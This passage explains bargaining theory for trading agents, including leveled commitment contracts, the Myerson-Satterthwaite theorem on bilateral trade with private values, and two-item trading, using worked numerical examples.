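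The arrangement is imperfect because each party has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw. Suppose the builder has another offer of 80 and the client has another quote of 30. Neither withdraws, although cancelling the contract without penalties would gain the builder 27.50 and the client 22.50.

Letting agents withdraw for a penalty also saves computation. An agent can bid using a rough estimate, work out the exact cost only if it wins, and withdraw if the job is unprofitable. This would have suited Sandholm's dispatch centres, which relied on rough estimates and sometimes had to honour awards that had become unprofitable.

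The experiments in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) compared penalties over sequences of contracts. Low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting. Total welfare depended less on the size of the penalty when agents looked ahead than when they were myopic.

Withdrawals undermine the proof that trading must end. Cancelling a contract can lower total welfare, so agents might sign and cancel the same contracts forever. Andersson and Sandholm (1998) found that penalties that rise over time prevent such loops if all agents share a clock, but are not guaranteed to if each agent uses its own.

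### Bargaining when values are private

An agent that knows only its own values has a reason to misstate them. A buyer that pretends to be less interested may get a lower price but risks losing the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem.

The model has one buyer and one seller, who has a single object. Each knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as random. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own interval. If the intervals overlap, no procedure can ensure that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider provides a subsidy or someone takes part despite expecting to lose.

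The theorem covers every possible procedure, including those with many rounds of offers, because of an argument called the revelation principle. Whatever strategies the agents would use in a procedure, a mediator could ask for their values and carry out those strategies for them. If neither agent would gain by changing its strategy in the original procedure, neither would gain by lying to the mediator, so it is enough to study procedures in which agents report their values honestly.

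Giving both agents a reason to report their values honestly can require an outside subsidy. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays the seller's value, its own report affects only whether it gets the object, not what it pays, so it has no reason to understate its value. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive the buyer's value. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7. Each agent gains 0.3, which is the whole gain from trade, so someone else has to provide the extra 0.3. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other payments can achieve efficient trade with a smaller average subsidy.

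The theorem doesn't apply if the buyer's value is certain to be higher than the seller's, because a fixed price between the two intervals always works. Fixed prices can also work if only a few values are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3, and both will accept a price of 2.

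### How much private values cost

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half of the time, and when it is, the average difference is 1/3, so the greatest possible expected gain is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, whatever the rules, the average gap between the two values in completed trades must be at least 1/2. Efficient trade is impossible because it would give an average of only 1/3. The best procedure leaves out the least valuable trades and makes only those where the gap is at least some amount t. The average gap is then

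t + (1 − t)/3,

which reaches 1/2 when t = 1/4. Trade therefore happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The probability of this is (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. This is about 84% of the possible 1/6, although 44% of worthwhile trades fail.

A simple procedure achieves this result. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. There is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone, in which a seller with value c and a buyer with value v name these prices:

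seller: 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer: 2v/3 + 1/12.

A seller who values an item at 0.4 asks for about 0.52. A buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they do not trade, although a trade would have gained them 0.2 in total. A buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55 and trades with the same seller at about 0.53.

Real bargainers may not play this equilibrium. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studies traders who reason only a step or two about each other. If each treats the other's price as random, they bargain too hard and trade only when the gap between their values is at least 1/2, which happens one time in eight. If each expects the other to bargain this hard, they concede more and trade about a third of the time, more often than in equilibrium.

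A broker doesn't easily fix this either. Making trade fully efficient would require an outsider to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the trade is worth. A broker that maximizes its own profit arranges a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2.

### What remains of the convergence theorem

The lemma behind the convergence theorem still holds when agents' values are private, so every deal that would raise total value has payments that would suit everyone involved. But agents who don't know each other's values may fail to agree on those payments, so trading can stop while such a deal remains. If nobody accepts a deal at a loss, each completed deal still raises total value.

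For this reason, Endriss and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite and restrict their results to cases where strategic behaviour does not prevent mutually beneficial deals. They aim to find out where acceptable deals lead, while other research studies how to give agents the right incentives in each negotiation.

The assumption is realistic when one designer controls all the agents. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* point out that the convergence theorem can also guide the design of agents that reach an optimal allocation on their own. A firm that writes the software for all its delivery depots can have them report their true costs, but it has no such control over another firm's software.

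The loss may be moderate even among strangers. Suppose two agents have additive utilities, their values for each item are random numbers between 0 and 1, and they bargain over each item separately in the way described above. An item is worth 1/2 on average to its first holder, and trade adds an average of 9/64. The average value per item is then about 0.64, which is 96% of the 2/3 they would reach by making every worthwhile trade.

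Untraded items stay with their original holders, so the starting allocation matters more than the convergence theorem suggests. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the analysis to more general preferences and find that, with uniformly distributed private information, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. Competition reduces the problem, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

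### Private values for two items

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents and two different items. Whether any procedure can ensure an efficient outcome without a subsidy depends on who owns the items at the start, as the table shows. "Possible" means that a procedure can do this for some distributions of the agents' values.

| Items | One agent owns both | Each agent owns one |
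|---|---|---|
| Complements | impossible | possible |
| Substitutes | possible | impossible |

If Ann owns both skis of a pair, and they are worthless apart, she and Bob face the same problem as any seller and buyer of a single object. But suppose Ann has the left ski and Bob the right, and each values the pair at a random amount between 0 and 1. Each can write down a bid, and the higher bidder gets both skis and pays that bid to the other. In equilibrium, each bids a third of their own value, so the pair always goes to whoever values it more.

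If two agents each own one ski of a pair, neither loses by taking part, because a single ski is worth nothing. Someone who owns both may need a high price to sell, because the pair is valuable. For substitutes, it is better for one agent to own both items, since that agent may be glad to give one up. Figueroa and Skreta even allow an agent to be better off with one item than with two, as might happen if the second were a patent with maintenance fees.
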